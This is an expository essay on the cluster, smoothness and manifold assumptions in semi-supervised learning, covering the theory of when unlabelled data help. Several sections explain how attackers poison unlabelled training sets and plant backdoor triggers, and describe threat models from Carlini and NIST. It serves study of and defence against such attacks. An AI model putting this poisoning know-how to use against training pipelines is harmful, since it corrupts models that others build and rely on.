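# The cluster and smoothness assumptions in semi-supervised learning, and how attackers exploit them

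## Learning from a few labels and many unlabelled examples

Semi-supervised learning methods train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. They usually assume that inputs close together in a region dense with data probably have the same label (the smoothness assumption), and that inputs in the same cluster probably do too (the cluster assumption). When these assumptions hold, a few dozen labels can replace thousands. But anyone who can add unlabelled examples to the training data could exploit them, because the classifier infers labels from how the inputs are arranged, and the added examples change that arrangement.

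### The setting

A classifier receives each input, x, as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the count of every word in an email. The input's label, y, is the class it belongs to, such as "horse" or "spam". If each input has only two numbers, it can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and the classifier can be pictured as colouring the sheet with one colour per class. The decision boundary is the line where two colours meet. A small colour photograph has about three thousand numbers, so a decision boundary for such photographs can't be drawn, but it is still where the regions for different classes meet.

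In ordinary supervised learning every training example is a pair (x, y). Semi-supervised learning has *l* such pairs plus *u* inputs with no labels, and *u* is usually far larger than *l*. Zhu, in *Semi-supervised classification*, gives the goal as a better classifier than the labelled pairs alone would produce. (Self-supervised learning shares the abbreviation "SSL" but is something else: the training program makes its own targets, for instance by hiding part of an input and training the model to fill it in.)

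Semi-supervised learning is useful because labels are often harder to get than unlabelled examples. Zhu notes that labelling can be slow and boring, and may require experts or special equipment. For one collection of telephone calls, expert transcribers needed up to 400 hours to write out a single hour of speech sound by sound, while anyone can record an hour of speech from the radio in an hour.

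*Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes a factory example in which a model trained on 250 labelled and 650 unlabelled samples came close to the error of a model trained on 900 labelled ones. The model predicted a quantity rather than a class, but unlabelled data reduces the need for labels in both cases. Labelling the 250 samples took 187.5 hours, or 45 minutes each. The reported 72.2% cut in labelling time is the share of samples, 650 out of 900, that nobody had to label.

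Other current uses also combine a few labels with many unlabelled examples. Physicists increasingly use these methods in astrophysics, cosmology and particle physics because they can reliably label only a small part of their data, according to *VERaiPHY* (2026). *Self-Training the Neurochaos Learning Algorithm* (2026) mentions uses in speech recognition and bioinformatics. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) reviews work on finding security flaws in program code, including a system that links similar functions in a graph and spreads labels along the links from a few labelled ones. Large language models learn first from unlabelled text but still require labelled data in later training, as Knauer, Rieger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Phantom*.

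### Why the inputs alone settle nothing

It is a little odd that unlabelled examples help, because a classifier predicts a label y from an input x, and an unlabelled example contains only x.

Probability notation makes the puzzle exact. Write p(x) for how often each input turns up, and p(y|x) for the chance of each label once the input is known. Together they describe the whole problem:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

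The classifier needs p(y|x), but unlabelled examples are draws from p(x). A billion of them would let us estimate p(x) very well but not p(y|x), because any p(x) can be multiplied by any p(y|x) to give a valid p(x, y). For example, one person may want to sort a folder of holiday photographs by who is in the picture, and another by whether the scene is indoors. Both tasks have the same p(x) but need different decision boundaries, and the unsorted photographs don't show which task someone has in mind.

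Semi-supervised learning therefore has to assume a link between p(x) and p(y|x) that makes some pairings of the two more plausible than others. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates this with two classes, −1 and +1. A few labelled points give little basis for classifying a single unlabelled point. Once many more unlabelled points show the shape of the data, −1 seems the more reasonable guess for that point, but only if we already expect labels to follow that shape.

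### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Class A has one labelled example, at 0, and class B has one, at 10. Unlabelled points lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.5.

A supervised method that ignores the unlabelled points might give every input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The decision boundary then falls halfway between the two labelled points, at 5. The point at 6 is 4 away from B's example and 6 away from A's, so the method labels it B.

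Under a "nearest-first" rule, the learner finds the unlabelled point closest to any labelled point and copies the label across. It then treats the new point as labelled and repeats the process until no unlabelled points remain.

| Step | Point taken | Nearest labelled point | Distance | Label copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
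| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 | B |

The point at 8.5 is 1.5 from its nearest labelled point, and for six steps in a row another unlabelled point is closer to a labelled one and is labelled first. The point at 8.5 then joins B, because it is 1.5 from the point at 10 and 2.5 from the point at 6. The point at 6 has changed class. If later inputs take the label of their nearest neighbour among all nine points, the boundary is now at 7.25, in the middle of the widest gap left by the unlabelled points.

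Whether that is an improvement depends on what A and B mean, which the positions alone don't show. Suppose the numbers are positions of houses along a road, in hundreds of metres, and the label is the village a house belongs to. An unbroken row of houses from 0 to 6, followed by a gap, looks like one village, so the nearest-first rule is probably right. Suppose instead that the label is the tax district, and that a surveyor drew the district line at 5.5. Then the house at 6 is in B, and the nearest-first rule has changed a correct label to a wrong one.

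The table also shows that a label can spread far from the example a person checked. A person assigned the A at 0, but the A at 6 is the result of six successive copies, and the rule never rechecks them. Modern image classifiers are far more complicated, but the leading semi-supervised methods also build on their own guesses. As Knauer and colleagues describe the process, the model starts from the labelled images and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. Once it is confident enough in a prediction, it trains on that guessed label as well.

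### Poisoning, and who might do it

Poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering training data. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates poisoning from evasion, where the attacker alters the trained model's input but not the model itself. Putting stickers on a stop sign is an example of evasion. The stickers don't change the classifier, so removing them fixes the error. After poisoning, the fault is in the classifier, which can misread a sign that nobody has touched.

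Attackers may have different goals. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks an input x\* and a wrong class y\*, and wants the finished model to put x\* in y\* while classifying everything else as usual. A backdoor is broader. It makes the model output a chosen class whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, which can be as simple as a small patch on an image. The attacker has to alter both the training data, to plant the association, and the test input, to activate it. Other attackers want to reduce the model's accuracy in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning, while Knauer and colleagues call it untargeted poisoning and suggest motives such as sabotaging a competitor or demanding a ransom to reveal which images are bad.

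A general loss of accuracy is the easiest of these to notice because it appears in the performance figures developers already check. Targeted poisoning may not affect those figures. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) checked in every experiment that the poisoned model kept its normal accuracy on ordinary test images. A dormant backdoor can also go unnoticed, because a clean test set contains no triggers to activate it.

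Attackers also differ in what they control. NIST lists the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the test inputs, the source code, and the ability to query the model. Poisoning an unlabelled set requires only the ability to add examples to it. In supervised learning, an attacker who has no way to attach wrong labels can use only correctly labelled examples, which makes the attack harder. With unlabelled data, the model supplies the labels, so the attacker has to get it to assign wrong ones.

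The attacker's knowledge matters just as much when interpreting a result. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most query it. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between. NIST argues that white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

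On that scale, Carlini's standard attacker is grey-box. This attacker knows the type of network, the training algorithm and some of the labelled examples, which Carlini notes could come from data leaks. It can also add examples amounting to less than 1% of the unlabelled set. This percentage is a poisoning rate, the attacker's examples as a share of a stated dataset. The attacker in Knauer and colleagues' work is weaker. It controls one phone or computer and can only upload images to a public platform before training starts, without knowing the algorithm or the network. It must guess some of the labelled images, but a long list of candidates with a few correct ones is enough, and getting a few right is plausible for well-known public datasets.

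### Why scraped data are an easy target

Developers who want a very large unlabelled dataset tend to collect material that strangers have posted on the web. Carlini gives the example of an image classifier whose developers scraped a billion pictures from Instagram. Reviewing them all at one second each, without a break, would take almost 32 years. NIST notes that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

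Careful inspection would help catch poisoned examples, but unlabelled data is attractive because nobody has to examine each example. A person who studies every image closely enough to catch a poisoned one might as well label it. Carlini makes this argument but adds that rejecting an obviously wrong image takes much less effort than labelling a right one, which I think is true only for some data. It may take a doctor to say whether a scan shows disease, for example, but anybody can reject a picture that plainly isn't a scan. Such quick screening makes crude poisoning harder but does little against images that look ordinary.

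### The benchmark datasets

Carlini's experiments use three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN consists of digits from house numbers in Google Street View. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra, somewhat easier ones. Stanford University's STL-10 has larger images of 96 by 96 pixels, with few labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled ones from a similar but broader range of pictures.

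*The STL-10 dataset* provides 500 labelled training images for each of its ten classes, or 5,000 in total. Carlini uses 1,000, probably one of the ten overlapping subsets that the dataset's makers predefined for ten training trials.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN are fully labelled, so researchers turn them into semi-supervised problems by discarding most of the labels. They typically keep 40 or 250, and 40 means four per class. The best methods cope well with so few labels. Carlini puts the error of FixMatch, a method from 2020, at 5% on CIFAR-10, where no older technique got below 45%. But people had already sorted the "unlabelled" images in these tests into the ten classes, so every image belongs to one of them. Scraped images may not fit any of the classes. STL-10's unlabelled images include things outside its ten classes, and Carlini considers it the most realistic of the three datasets.

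## What the assumptions say and how they differ

Semi-supervised learning needs a link between p(x) and p(y|x). Researchers usually state that link as the smoothness, cluster, low-density separation or manifold assumption, all four of which Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) set out in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*. The assumptions overlap so much that researchers sometimes merge them, but some datasets satisfy one and violate another.

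### Smoothness through dense regions

Ordinary supervised learning already relies on a smoothness assumption, meaning that if two inputs are close, their labels should be close too. In classification, where labels are discrete, close inputs should have the same label. Without some such assumption, we could not generalize from a finite training set to new inputs.

Under the semi-supervised form of the smoothness assumption, two close inputs should have the same label if they lie in a region dense with data. This looks weaker than the ordinary form because it excludes neighbours in sparse regions, but it allows chaining. If x₁ is close to x₂ and x₂ is close to x₃, all in one dense region, then x₁ and x₃ should share a label even if they are far apart. The same applies to the two ends of any dense path. Chaining the ordinary form would put every input in one class, because small steps through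 empty space can connect any input to any other.

In the example of houses along a road, the semi-supervised assumption therefore groups the house at 6 with the one at 0, because an unbroken row of houses connects them, rather than with the house at 8.5, which is nearer but across a gap.

Long chains can be unreliable because each step only probably preserves the label. If each step independently had a 99% chance of preserving it, the chance that every step did so would be 94% for a chain of six steps and 37% for a chain of a hundred.

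The word "smoothness" can also mislead, because labels don't have to change gradually across the decision boundary. For classes, the assumption is that labels stay the same within dense regions and change only where data are sparse, and that change can be arbitrarily abrupt. In the road example, the assumption doesn't constrain the labels between 6 and 8.5. Chapelle and colleagues admit that "continuity" would be more accurate, and suggest that the usual term may come from regression, the prediction of quantities, where outputs often do vary smoothly.

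### Clusters and sparse boundaries

Under the cluster assumption, inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Chapelle and colleagues consider this reasonable because classes exist at all. If objects formed one dense continuum, people would probably never have sorted them into classes. The argument works well for cats and dogs but is weaker where somebody imposes a cut-off. For example, exam marks can bunch around a pass mark of 50, which puts passes and fails in the same cluster.

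The assumption runs in one direction only. Two classes should rarely share a cluster, but one class may fill several.

How the cluster assumption relates to semi-supervised smoothness depends on the definition of a cluster. One common definition is a set of points that short curves can connect without leaving high-density regions. Under that definition, the cluster assumption is a special case of semi-supervised smoothness, because smoothness already applies along high-density paths. This does not hold under other definitions. The k-means algorithm, for instance, assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, so it can split a long dense band into two clusters with no gap between them.

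Low-density separation applies the same idea to the decision boundary, which should run through regions where data are sparse. A boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster into two classes. Conversely, if a cluster contains many objects of both classes, the boundary has to cross it. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. An image exactly on the boundary between "0" and "1" would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

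They call the two formulations equivalent, which is right if "dense" means the same thing in both, but the two can still lead to different results. Suppose a hamlet with no labelled houses stands between villages A and B, separated from A by an empty kilometre and from B by a few scattered houses. The cluster assumption keeps the hamlet together but doesn't determine which village it belongs to. An algorithm that looks for the sparsest route will put the boundary in the empty kilometre and so assign the hamlet to B.

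### Rigollet's formal version

These definitions are still too loose for a proof. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, started from Seeger's informal version, in which two inputs should have the same label if a path between them passes only through regions of relatively high density. This version doesn't account for labels that are partly random, in which case the two inputs' labels may differ by chance, and it doesn't define how high "relatively high" is.

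When labels are random, η(x) denotes the probability that input x has label 1 rather than 0. The best label for x is 1 if η(x) is at least ½, and 0 otherwise. Rigollet requires only the best label to be constant within a cluster. Equivalently, two inputs from the same cluster must be at least as likely to have the same label as different ones. If every input in a cluster has a 60% chance of label 1, the cluster meets this condition even though 40% of its labels are 0, because two inputs from it have the same label with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

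To define "relatively high", choose a number λ above zero and keep the region where the density reaches it:

Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

The clusters are the connected components of Γ(λ), the separate pieces within which a continuous path can join any two points. The cluster assumption is that the best label is constant on each piece.

The choice of λ matters a lot. Suppose two equally common classes each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 4 apart. The combined density is about 0.20 at each centre and 0.054 halfway between them, where the best label changes.

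- With λ = 0.1, there are two clusters with one best label each, so the assumption holds. The clusters contain about 77% of the inputs.
- With λ = 0.05, the dip no longer separates them. There is one cluster with two best labels, and the assumption is false.
- With λ = 0.25, no region is dense enough, so the assumption is true but useless.

Lowering λ makes the assumption stricter, because it then covers more inputs and can merge clusters. Rigollet treats λ as a measure of the user's confidence in the assumption. Unlabelled data can't determine which λ to choose, since checking whether clusters are pure requires labels. Outside the clusters the assumption doesn't apply, so the classifier can rely only on its labelled examples.

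Using a single λ for the whole dataset is also a drawback, as Rigollet acknowledges, because some clusters show up only at different density levels. A λ low enough to detect a sparse cluster might merge two denser ones. Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2012), in *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference*, also object to the sharp cutoff at λ, because the assumption applies fully to an input just above it but not at all to a neighbour just below.

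#### Thin connections and small gaps

In an earlier version of the paper, Rigollet stated the assumption for plain connected components. Under that definition, two discs joined by a line with no width form one component, even though the line has zero area and so contains a randomly drawn input with probability zero. The published version requires the region to have some thickness everywhere, meaning that a small ball around any point in it must contain at least a certain volume of the region. When an algorithm estimates the region from data, a "clipping" step deletes the parts that are too thin.

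The published version also merges pieces that nearly touch. Two points belong to the same cluster if a chain of points within the region links them in steps no longer than a chosen distance, s₀. Rigollet calls this the Strong Cluster Assumption.

A narrow strip joins two clusters if its density reaches λ, but a line with no width does not. A row of dense patches also joins them if the gaps are no wider than s₀.

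With a finite number *m* of unlabelled examples, the clusters are blurred and an algorithm can't resolve very small gaps. Rigollet's theory allows s₀ to shrink as 1/(3 log *m*), so increasing *m* from a thousand to a million only halves s₀, from about 0.048 to 0.024.

### The manifold assumption

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat up close. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The manifold assumption is that the data lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that labels vary smoothly along it.

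This helps because high-dimensional space is enormous. If we divide the range of each number into ten intervals, an input with one number can fall into ten cells. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers and can fall into 10³⁰⁷² cells, so no dataset could fill enough of them to estimate a density. Distances between pairs of points also become more alike as dimensions increase, which makes them less informative. But photographs of a cup on a turntable, with fixed lighting and a fixed camera, vary only with the cup's angle. They therefore lie along a curve, and an algorithm can measure distance along that curve instead of straight through pixel space.

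Unlike the other assumptions, the manifold assumption doesn't need a gap between classes. For example, photographs of a head turning steadily from left to right might be labelled "facing left" or "facing right". The label changes at the frontal view, where there are as many photographs as anywhere else. The cluster assumption and low-density separation both fail, because one dense cluster contains two classes. The manifold assumption can still help, because a learner that has one labelled photograph at each end and measures distance along the curve the photographs form will put the boundary near the middle. The cluster assumption can also hold without a low-dimensional manifold, for instance when two classes form well-separated balls that extend in every dimension.

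Researchers define these assumptions differently. Azizyan and colleagues treat the manifold assumption as a special case of the cluster assumption, in which the clusters themselves are low-dimensional. This works because their cluster assumption requires the predicted quantity to vary very smoothly over each cluster, but not to be constant. Some researchers use a stricter version of the manifold assumption, which the turning head violates, where all points on one manifold have the same label.

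### Hard cases

#### Two interleaved half-moons

Suppose two classes form half-circle arcs of radius 1, with the tip of one arc reaching into the hollow of the other. In a standard layout, the arcs come within 0.5 of each other, while the two ends of a single arc are 2 apart in a straight line. A point at the top of the upper arc is 0.5 from the nearest tip of the lower arc but 1.41 from either end of its own, so straight-line distance can be a misleading guide to which points share a class.

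All the semi-supervised assumptions fit this case, since each arc is a dense path, a cluster and a one-dimensional manifold. Low-density separation works only for a classifier that can form a curved boundary, because any straight line cuts through at least one of the arcs.

Azizyan and colleagues define a distance that captures the difference. To get from x₁ to x₂, choose the path γ that minimises

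∫ exp(−α · p(γ(t))) dt

Here p is a slightly smoothed version of the density, and α controls how much density affects distance. If α is 0, the result is the ordinary straight-line distance. A larger α shortens distances through dense regions. Suppose α · p is 3 along the arcs and 0 between them. The full length of an arc, 3.14, then becomes 3.14 × e⁻³, or about 0.16, while the gap between the arcs stays at 0.5. The far end of a point's own arc is now closer to it than the other arc is.

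#### Two overlapping bell curves

If the centres of the two bell curves from the earlier example are only 1.5 apart, the peaks merge into one and the best boundary runs through the densest point, where the density is about 0.30. The cluster assumption is then false for any λ below this density, because the single cluster contains points with different best labels, and useless for any λ above it, because there are no clusters.

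The chance of the right-hand class rises gradually, from 18% one unit left of the middle to 82% one unit right of it. People who misread "smoothness" expect this kind of gradual change, but the semi-supervised assumption fails here. Even the best possible boundary misclassifies about 23% of inputs. An algorithm that requires low-density separation can do much worse, because it pushes the boundary into one of the tails and gives nearly every input the same label. The manifold assumption doesn't help either, because each input is a single number, with no extra dimensions to remove.

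#### One cluster, two classes

Whether the cluster assumption holds depends on the labels as well as the data. Photographs of huskies and malamutes may form a single cluster of sled dogs, which satisfies the assumption if the label is "dog" but violates it if the label is the breed. A higher density threshold λ might reveal two dense cores, one for each breed. If it doesn't, only labels can show where the boundary between the breeds lies. Rigollet's method would take a majority vote within the cluster and assign every photograph in it to the breed with more labelled examples.

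#### One class, several clusters

All the assumptions allow a class to form more than one cluster. For example, handwritten sevens with a bar through them may form a separate cluster from those without. If nobody has labelled a barred seven, that cluster has no label to spread, and nothing in the assumptions links it to the other sevens. Four labelled examples per class, as in the smallest CIFAR-10 tests, can cover at most four clusters of each class. In Rigollet's formula, a cluster without labelled examples produces a tied vote of zero to zero and gets class 0 by default.

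### Close by which measure?

In a survey of theoretical results, Mey and Loog point out that the smoothness assumption depends on what "close" means. Two points can be close because the straight-line distance between them is small or because they belong to the same cluster.

Even the gaps depend on how we measure position. If we replace the positions of the nine houses (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8.5 and 10) with their places in the row, from first to ninth, the houses become evenly spaced and the gap after 6 disappears. A rule that relies on gaps can then no longer separate the villages, even though the houses and villages haven't changed.

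The simplest way to measure the distance between two images is to compare their pixels, but this often disagrees with human judgement. If a picture shows vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the pattern by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The two images are then as far apart as possible in pixel distance, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) note in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that views of one object from different angles can also be relatively far apart in pixel space, even though they share a label.

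We can also compare images by their learned features, the internal list of numbers a neural network computes from an image before choosing a class. In a well-trained network, two views of a car may have similar features although their pixels differ greatly, and two images that look identical can have very different features. A dataset can therefore have clean clusters by one measure and none by the other. Learned features change with training, so their clusters depend partly on the labels used in training, including any wrong ones.

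### Smooth labels and smooth networks

The smoothness assumption is about the true labels of similar inputs, not a trained network's outputs. Even when similar inputs share a true label, a network may classify them very differently. For example, an attacker can alter an input slightly to make the network misclassify it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues started with correctly classified images and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong class. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of examples, a network classified every altered picture as an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes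 about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the smoothness assumption doesn't hold for deep neural networks. But they wrote that tiny changes to an image don't normally change its class, so they accepted the assumption for the true labels.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pair of training images from different classes. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then attacked networks they had trained in the standard way. Their datasets included MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection.

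| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Largest change the attacker may make | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (smaller network) | 0.737 | 0.1 | 99.20% | 59.83% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 95.85% | 2.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 93.47% | 7.89% |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some pixel value. The attacker could change each value by at most 8 steps, yet the network misclassified every attacked image. The separation figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

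Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and smooth when such a gap exists. Suppose different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An image from class A is then at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from class A and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

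The proof assumes that we know where all the members of each class are, which no learner does. The gap shows that no images of another class lie within a very short pixel distance of an image, but this doesn't make pixel distance a good guide to class in general. A new photograph may have no neighbours that close, and its nearest neighbour can easily belong to another class.

Training can make networks smoother. For each CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply its output could change near a typical test image. The estimate was 426 for the standard network and 8 for the smoothest one, which classified 52.32% of attacked images correctly but had an accuracy of only 84.69% on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to current training methods and see no inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*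 (2024) also describes the difficulty as one of learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

A semi-supervised method that trains on its own guesses needs both kinds of smoothness. Even if an unlabelled image shows a horse and is almost identical to a labelled image of a horse, the network may guess "ostrich" and then learn from that guess.

Researchers disagree about whether the network is at fault. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns that predict the class well, though people can't interpret them and small changes can destroy them. On this view, the network responds to real information in the data, but the distance measure that people chose doesn't match the data's geometry. A change that is tiny when measured in pixels may alter one of these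 patterns a lot.

Their evidence includes networks that learned to classify ordinary images from training sets in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that interpretation, arguing that if the patterns were as useful as natural image features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

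*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) allows for both explanations. Some adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns in the data, while others exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues' early results are consistent with a mix of the two. When they tested classifiers on adversarial digits made for a different classifier, error ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. A pattern in the data could explain the examples that fool many networks, but probably not those that fool only one.

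## When unlabelled data help and when they mislead

With no attacker present, unlabelled data can replace most of the labels, provided the cluster assumption holds and the learner can find the clusters. Without a link between p(x) and p(y|x), unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed for some simple tasks by at most a factor of about two. Theorists have worked out the cases between these two, and experiments on images show what happens when some of the unlabelled data don't belong to any of the classes.

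### If the learner knows the clusters

Suppose the learner has unlimited unlabelled data and can therefore locate the clusters exactly. It then needs labels only to match clusters to classes, which it can do by majority vote among the labelled examples in each cluster. If 60% of a cluster's inputs have label 1, a vote among 11 random labels from that cluster picks the wrong class 25% of the time. With 101 labels the error rate is 2%, and with 401 it is less than 0.01%.

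The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of labels, meaning that each extra batch of a given size divides it by roughly the same factor. Castelli and Cover (1995) proved a result of this kind for data in which each class has its own distribution of inputs and p(x) is a mixture of those distributions. Singh, Nowak and Zhu explain in *Unlabeled data* (2008) that the mixture must be "identifiable", meaning that only one set of component distributions could have produced it. In ordinary supervised learning with *l* labels, the excess error (the part above the lowest possible error) typically falls as 1/√*l* or 1/*l*, so halving it takes four times or twice as many labels, respectively.

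The error falls faster when the clusters are purer. A cluster whose labels split 51:49 needs far more labelled examples than one with a 60:40 split. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), the survey by Mey and Loog, notes that the analysis fails when a cluster's two labels are equally likely, so no single exponential rate applies to every problem.

### If the learner has to find them

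Singh and colleagues asked when a finite unlabelled set is enough to find the clusters. Their inputs lie in a *d*-dimensional unit cube, and the quantity to predict varies smoothly within each cluster but can jump between clusters. The learner joins two points if a chain of closely spaced unlabelled points connects them and the estimated density changes little along the way.

Whether unlabelled data help depends on the width of the gap between clusters relative to the spacing of the data. The average spacing is roughly *l*^(−1/*d*) for labelled points and *u*^(−1/*d*) for unlabelled ones.

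| Clusters | Do unlabelled data help? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap wider than the labelled spacing | No | The labelled points already reveal the gap |
| Gap between the two spacings | Yes | Only the unlabelled points reveal it |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the unlabelled spacing | No | Neither set reveals it |
| Overlap wider than the unlabelled spacing | Yes | The density jumps where the overlap begins |

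With 100 labelled and 100 million unlabelled points in two dimensions, the spacings are 0.1 and 0.0001, leaving out constants and logarithms, so unlabelled data help with any gap between those widths. For a fairly smooth target, the bound on the squared error then improves from *l*^(−1/2), or 0.1, to *l*^(−2/3), or about 0.05. In ten dimensions, the same numbers of points give spacings of 0.63 and 0.16, so unlabelled data help with a much narrower range of gaps. The theorem also assumes that *u* is much larger than *l*^(2*d*), which is 100 million in the two-dimensional example but 10⁴⁰ in ten dimensions.

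The overlap in the last row of the table shows up only because Singh and colleagues assume clusters with sharp edges, which two overlapping bell curves don't have. If the learner can't resolve the clusters, its error bound is still about as good as the best possible bound for supervised learning. But this protection also requires the target to be smooth within each cluster.

These results help explain some more pessimistic ones. Rigollet showed that unlabelled data don't improve the rate at which error falls for a fixed collection of problems that satisfy the cluster assumption. According to Singh and colleagues, Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) made a similar argument for the manifold assumption. If the gap has a fixed width, enough labelled points will eventually reveal it, so unlabelled points don't improve the long-run rate. They can still help a lot when there are too few labels to reveal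 the gap, as is probably the case with 40.

### Self-training and the expansion condition

Many semi-supervised methods train a neural network on guessed labels, without explicitly mapping out clusters, and penalise it for giving different outputs on altered versions of the same input. This penalty is called consistency regularisation. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that combining guessed labels with this penalty can correct wrong guesses under a condition they call expansion.

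Two inputs are neighbours if small changes or permitted alterations, such as shifting an image slightly, can make them coincide. Let V be any set of inputs, N(V) the set together with all its neighbours, and Pᵢ the distribution of inputs in class i. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1} for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a

Any set that makes up at most a share *a* of the class must become at least *c* times larger when we include its neighbours, or cover the whole class. This rules out bottlenecks and isolated groups within a class.

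Expansion helps a second model correct the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model labels a small group of horse photographs "ostrich". The second model trains on the first model's labels but must treat neighbours alike, so it can either correct the group to "horse" or extend "ostrich" to the group's neighbours. If *c* is 6, those neighbours are at least five times as common as the group, and most are correctly labelled "horse". Extending the error therefore contradicts more of the first model's labels than correcting it does.

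The theorem bounds the error of the best second model:

final error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (error of the guesses) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

Here μ is an upper limit on the share of inputs whose true label a permitted alteration could change. If 10% of the guesses in every class are wrong, *c* is 6 and μ is negligible, the final error is at most 4%. If *c* were 3, the bound would be no better than the original error, so Wei and colleagues require *c* to be greater than 3.

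The first guesses also have to be reasonably good. The theorem requires fewer than a third of the guesses in each class to be wrong, and *c* in the formula can't exceed 1 divided by the largest share of wrong guesses in any class. If 30% are wrong, *c* is at most 3.33, and the theorem guarantees only that the error falls from 30% to about 26%. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes another theorem that similarly requires the error of the first guesses to be below a fixed constant.

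Isolated clusters violate the condition. If barred sevens make up 5% of all sevens and have no neighbours among the other sevens, including their neighbours doesn't enlarge the set. If the first model then labels every barred seven a "1", none of them has a correctly labelled neighbour that the second model could use to correct the mistake.

Expansion is also hard to check, because it is a property of the whole distribution rather than the training set. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, each class is a bell curve in *d* dimensions. When *d* is 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, two random members of a class are typically about 1.4 apart, but neighbours must be within 0.018. The class satisfies expansion although practically no two training examples are neighbours. Wei and colleagues also tested the idea on pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, because they could search everything it can produce,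 which nobody can do for the distribution of real photographs. They found correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images among the generator's possible outputs, while the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away.

In return, the number of unlabelled examples the theory requires grows only polynomially with the dimension, as long as a network can separate the classes by a wide margin. The number grows exponentially for earlier methods that estimate the clusters directly, including Rigollet's and Singh and colleagues'.

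### How little unlabelled data can do without a link

*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) examines how many labels a learner needs when it is given p(x) in full, which is more than any unlabelled set could provide, but no information about how p(x) relates to the labels.

Their simplest task has inputs on a line, with class 1 up to an unknown threshold and class 0 beyond it. A supervised learner can place its boundary at the rightmost labelled example of class 1. To get an error below 1% with 95% probability, it needs at most ln(1/0.05)/0.01, or about 300 labels. A learner that knows p(x) can do better by looking at the gap between the nearest labelled examples of the two classes and placing its boundary where half the gap's probability lies on each side. Their bound for this learner is about 184 labels, and the saving approaches a factor of two as the required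 confidence rises.

When the classifier is a threshold on a line, knowing that p(x) has two clear clusters doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case any more than knowing that it is flat. We can rescale the line until the inputs are evenly spread, and every threshold is still a threshold. The worst case includes thresholds that cut through the middle of a cluster, which only a cluster assumption would rule out.

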